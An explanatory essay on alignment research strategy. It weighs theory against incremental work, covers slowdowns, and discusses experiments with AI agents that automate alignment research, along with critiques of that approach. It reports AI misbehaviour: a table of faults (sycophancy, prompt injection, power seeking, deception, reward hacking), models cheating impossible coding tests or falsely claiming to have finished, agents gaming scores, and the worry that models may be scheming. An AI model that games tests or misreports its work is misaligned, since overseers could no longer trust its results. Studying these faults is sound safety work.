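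If AI will arrive soon, the case is stronger for incremental work and the kind of interpretability that Nanda's team does, provided such work can succeed at all. Critics say it probably can't, and they prefer slower work that could lead to a real solution. Suppose a theory has a 20% chance of solving the problem if researchers have time to finish it, and the methods that will be ready sooner have a 2% chance. The theory is then the better bet if the chance of having enough time is above 10%. Wentworth thinks there is roughly a 10% chance that rewarding good behaviour and fixing problems as they appear will work. If the faster methods have that chance, the theory is the better bet only if it is more likely than not to be finished in time. If they have a 20% chance, the theory is never the better bet, even with unlimited time. So two people who agree about when AI will arrive can still choose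 different work if they disagree about whether current methods can succeed.

### Moving the deadline

Someone who believes only slow work will succeed can also try to get more time for it. Benson-Tilsen writes in *Abstract advice* that ordinary science is "too slow to solve alignment". He wants research on more capable AI to stop, and he thinks finding ways to raise human intelligence is a better investment than working on alignment directly.

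He thinks most work on current systems barely counts as alignment research, but he values some of it because it makes the dangers of AI easier for other people to see. In the comments he says that really good work of this kind may be significantly more important than actual alignment research, because it could help slow AI down. He thinks a slowdown is more likely to work than alignment research, and more likely to help soon.

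People can want a slowdown without expecting very capable AI within a few years. According to *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord thinks AGI could easily be more than a decade away but still supports a moratorium on superintelligence and a verifiable agreement between the United States and China.

A long slowdown in AI development would help theorists most. A short one would mainly help people doing incremental work, who could use an extra year to test their methods on the latest models, while a theory that needs fifty years would hardly benefit. How a slowdown affects the choice therefore depends on how long governments could keep an agreement to slow down in force, which can't be learned from alignment research.

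### AI systems that do the research

If AI systems could do alignment research, the field might get a lot done even in little time. A company could run thousands of copies of a model at once, which would help with work that can be divided. The copies might also work through a chain of steps faster than people do, though they couldn't speed up an experiment that takes a month to run.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested a limited version of this idea. For each of ten known faults, they gave agents running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8 a smaller language model with that fault and had the agents invent ways to train the fault away.

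| Fault | What the model does |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Drops a true answer because the user believes otherwise |
| Jailbreaks | Helps with a harmful request that the user has disguised |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in a document or a tool's output |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful steps to gain an advantage it does not need |
| Deception | Under pressure, says things it knows to be false |
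| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group affect what it writes |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it should not |
| Reward hacking | Games a measure of success and ignores what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know |

Five agents worked simultaneously on each fault for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a shared survey of earlier research, chose a method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results. It then trained the model for about half an hour on a single chip and sent it to a separate evaluator. The agents could see each other's results. They were not allowed to use test questions or copy answers from a stronger model. The evaluator also disqualified any method that clearly made the model worse at general knowledge, mathematics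 or following instructions.

For each test, the evaluator measured what fraction of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score the training had closed. A model that improved from 0.6 to 0.8 had closed half the gap. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these fractions over three to five tests. With two tests, the geometric mean is the square root of the product of the two fractions. A method that closed 90% of the gap on one test and 10% on the other would therefore score 30%, compared with 50% under an ordinary average. A method that didn't improve the model's score on one of the tests got zero overall. This made it hard for the agents to do well by exploiting the quirks of a single test.

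For all ten faults, the leading method also beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never been told about. The methods the researchers selected for further testing kept working on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. They also reduced nearly all the faults in simulated conversations designed to provoke them.

Chen and colleagues then compared the agents with 28 technical AI safety researchers, who had an average of two and a half years' experience and had each written a paper on at least one of the faults. Each researcher had up to eight hours to propose a training method. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the faults, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The agents cost about $4 an hour to run, compared with the researchers' pay of $150 an hour.

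However, the people had to submit their ideas without seeing any results, while the agents could try about 150 methods and learn from each one. Picking the highest-scoring of 150 methods also makes that method look better than it is. If all the methods were equally good and each score had a random error with a standard deviation of 2 points, the top score would be about 5 points too high. Chen and colleagues do not call this a direct comparison, and they add that researchers at the leading companies might have done better than their volunteers.

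In a separate test, 30 new runs started from the human ideas and 30 from whatever the agents chose. The human ideas made no clear difference. This suggests that the agents did not need a person to tell them where to begin, at least when they had a score to improve and existing research to read.

The experiment favours incremental work if the faults people can already measure are the ones that matter, or if enough of them will show up in weaker models before they become dangerous. It could also be a reason for people to leave that work, because if an agent can improve a score for $4 an hour, a human researcher may do more good on problems that have no score. In his interview with Wiblin, Ord drew a similar distinction about AI research in general, saying that current models may be able to make progress by improving a score but have not yet shown that they can produce rare creative ideas.

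The agents' methods varied little. For sycophancy, 98% of their proposals used the same basic approach, and for power seeking 95% did. A thousand copies of one model may therefore add much less to a research portfolio than a thousand people would.

### Research that only looks right

Chen's agents had an evaluator to check whether they had succeeded. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK government's AI Security Institute consider what could happen without one. They worry about a plan in which each generation of AI systems helps to align the next and to assess whether it is safe.

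Chen and colleagues tried something like one step of this plan. They had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on an audit of the ten faults, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. But Sonnet had learned from the audit what to fix. At some point in the plan, the systems would have to decide what to audit for and what a good result proves.

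Bowkis and colleagues expect problems with automated alignment research even if the AI researchers are not scheming. Much of alignment research consists of judgements that nobody can reliably check, such as how much we can infer about a more capable system from a test of honesty. If people train AI researchers by rewarding work they approve of, the remaining mistakes will tend to be the ones people don't notice. Some mistakes may also be unlike any that a person would make. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model that it is being tested. People will also have far more research to review.

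Even correct papers can add up to a wrong conclusion. Suppose people initially think a new model is as likely to be scheming as not, and each of ten papers halves the odds that it is. If the papers are independent, the chance of scheming falls to about 0.1%. Now suppose the papers all rely on the same theory of how models behave, and the theory has a 20% chance of being false. If it is false, the papers would have looked just as reassuring for a scheming model. Taking that possibility into account, the chance of scheming is about 17%, and a company that treated the papers as independent would underestimate it by a factor of more than 150.

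Human researchers share assumptions too, and Bowkis and colleagues accept that human research contains undetected errors. They argue that automated research will probably be worse, but they have not measured the difference. Their examples of bad behaviour come mostly from other kinds of work. When given impossible programming tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of cases. Chen's monitor caught cheating in only 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%), and in 26 of those the agent had resubmitted an unchanged model to try for a better score by chance. But Chen's tasks were possible to complete, and the monitor may have missed some cheating.

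In most sciences, researchers eventually find and correct their mistakes. Physicists believed for decades that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether, and nobody came to harm before experiments and a better theory corrected them. Bowkis and colleagues think alignment researchers may not get that chance, because a mistaken assessment could lead a company to release a dangerous system. This extends Yudkowsky's worry about having one critical try to the research itself.

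Bowkis and colleagues see two possible remedies. Researchers could learn to predict how a system trained on tasks people can check will behave on tasks they can't. Or they could break a difficult judgement into parts that are easier for people to check. The first requires a much better understanding of how networks learn, and the second is an attempt to solve one of the central problems. So if Bowkis and colleagues are right, people can't leave the hard parts to AI systems until they have made progress on some of those parts themselves.

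### Using theory to filter the results

Two of Bowkis's co-authors, Geoffrey Irving and Jacob Pfau, are trying to automate alignment research anyway. As Clark reported, researchers from the institute's alignment team and from Timaeus, which applies singular learning theory to alignment, started the non-profit Sequent (now Resolution) in June 2026. Irving, formerly the institute's chief scientist, leads its research. The other founders include Daniel Murfet and Jesse Hoogland of Timaeus.

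The founders think superintelligence may arrive within a few years, and that AI companies' experiments won't give anyone good reason to be confident beforehand that it will be safe. They know of no approach that is likely to succeed alone, so they plan to pursue several, including theories of how networks learn, ways of overseeing systems that people can't check unaided, agent foundations, and experiments on the personas that language models adopt. They hope to have 40 to 80 staff within two years, and set out to raise an initial $100 million to $150 million.

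The founders want the work done in one organisation partly because some of it has to happen in order. If separate organisations exchange ideas every six months and superintelligence is three years away, they can do so only six times. The founders also expect partial successes to complement each other. For example, a theory of learning might show when in training a model's behaviour is easiest to change, and a method of oversight might show what to change it to.

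Resolution's founders, who write that "a proof is worth a thousand experiments", argue that theory makes automation more useful because it helps people reject bad results. Suppose AI systems produce 1,000 ideas, of which 10 are good, and an experiment passes 90% of the good ideas and 10% of the bad ones. About 9 good ideas and 99 bad ones pass, so only 8% of those that pass are good. If a theoretical check is equally accurate and its errors are independent of the experiment's, about 8 good ideas and 10 bad ones pass both, so 45% are good.

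The second check helps much less if it tends to fail in the same ways as the first, which could easily happen if one model both designs the experiments and writes the proofs. The theory also has to describe real networks, and researchers still dispute whether singular learning theory does. The founders concede that their proofs will cover simplified cases and that experiments will therefore always add something. They also say that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, and that AI systems do not yet match the judgement of the best human researchers, so they plan to rely on people for it. Chen's agents gained nothing from human starting ideas, but they already had a definition of success.

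Automated research would help theorists most if it worked, because it would weaken the objection that theory takes too long. For it to work, AI systems must become good at theory before they become dangerous, and people must be able to tell good theory from bad. The founders say they are not confident that automation will work in time.

In July 2026, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) promised Resolution $160 million. The funder's chief executive called this "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet", according to Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026). Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* explains that $52 million of the total depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing the work needs. After a couple of months, Resolution had merged with Timaeus and had nearly 30 staff, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 445*.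 It is too early to expect research results.

The team that Irving and Pfau came from had already supported a wider range of approaches. It ran the Alignment Project, a fund for outside researchers whose first round supports 60 projects. The total available is £27 million, according to the AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. That includes $7.5 million from OpenAI, which said in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that it wanted to support approaches that people can pursue outside the leading companies. The funded teams do not yet seem to have published results showing which projects are succeeding.

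Resolution's founders also think it would be useful to learn why alignment is hard. They chose not to join an AI company partly because they may "need to yell" if they find only obstacles, and they think yelling is easier from outside. Clearly showing why alignment is hard would help Benson-Tilsen's case for stopping, even if it brought nobody closer to a solution.
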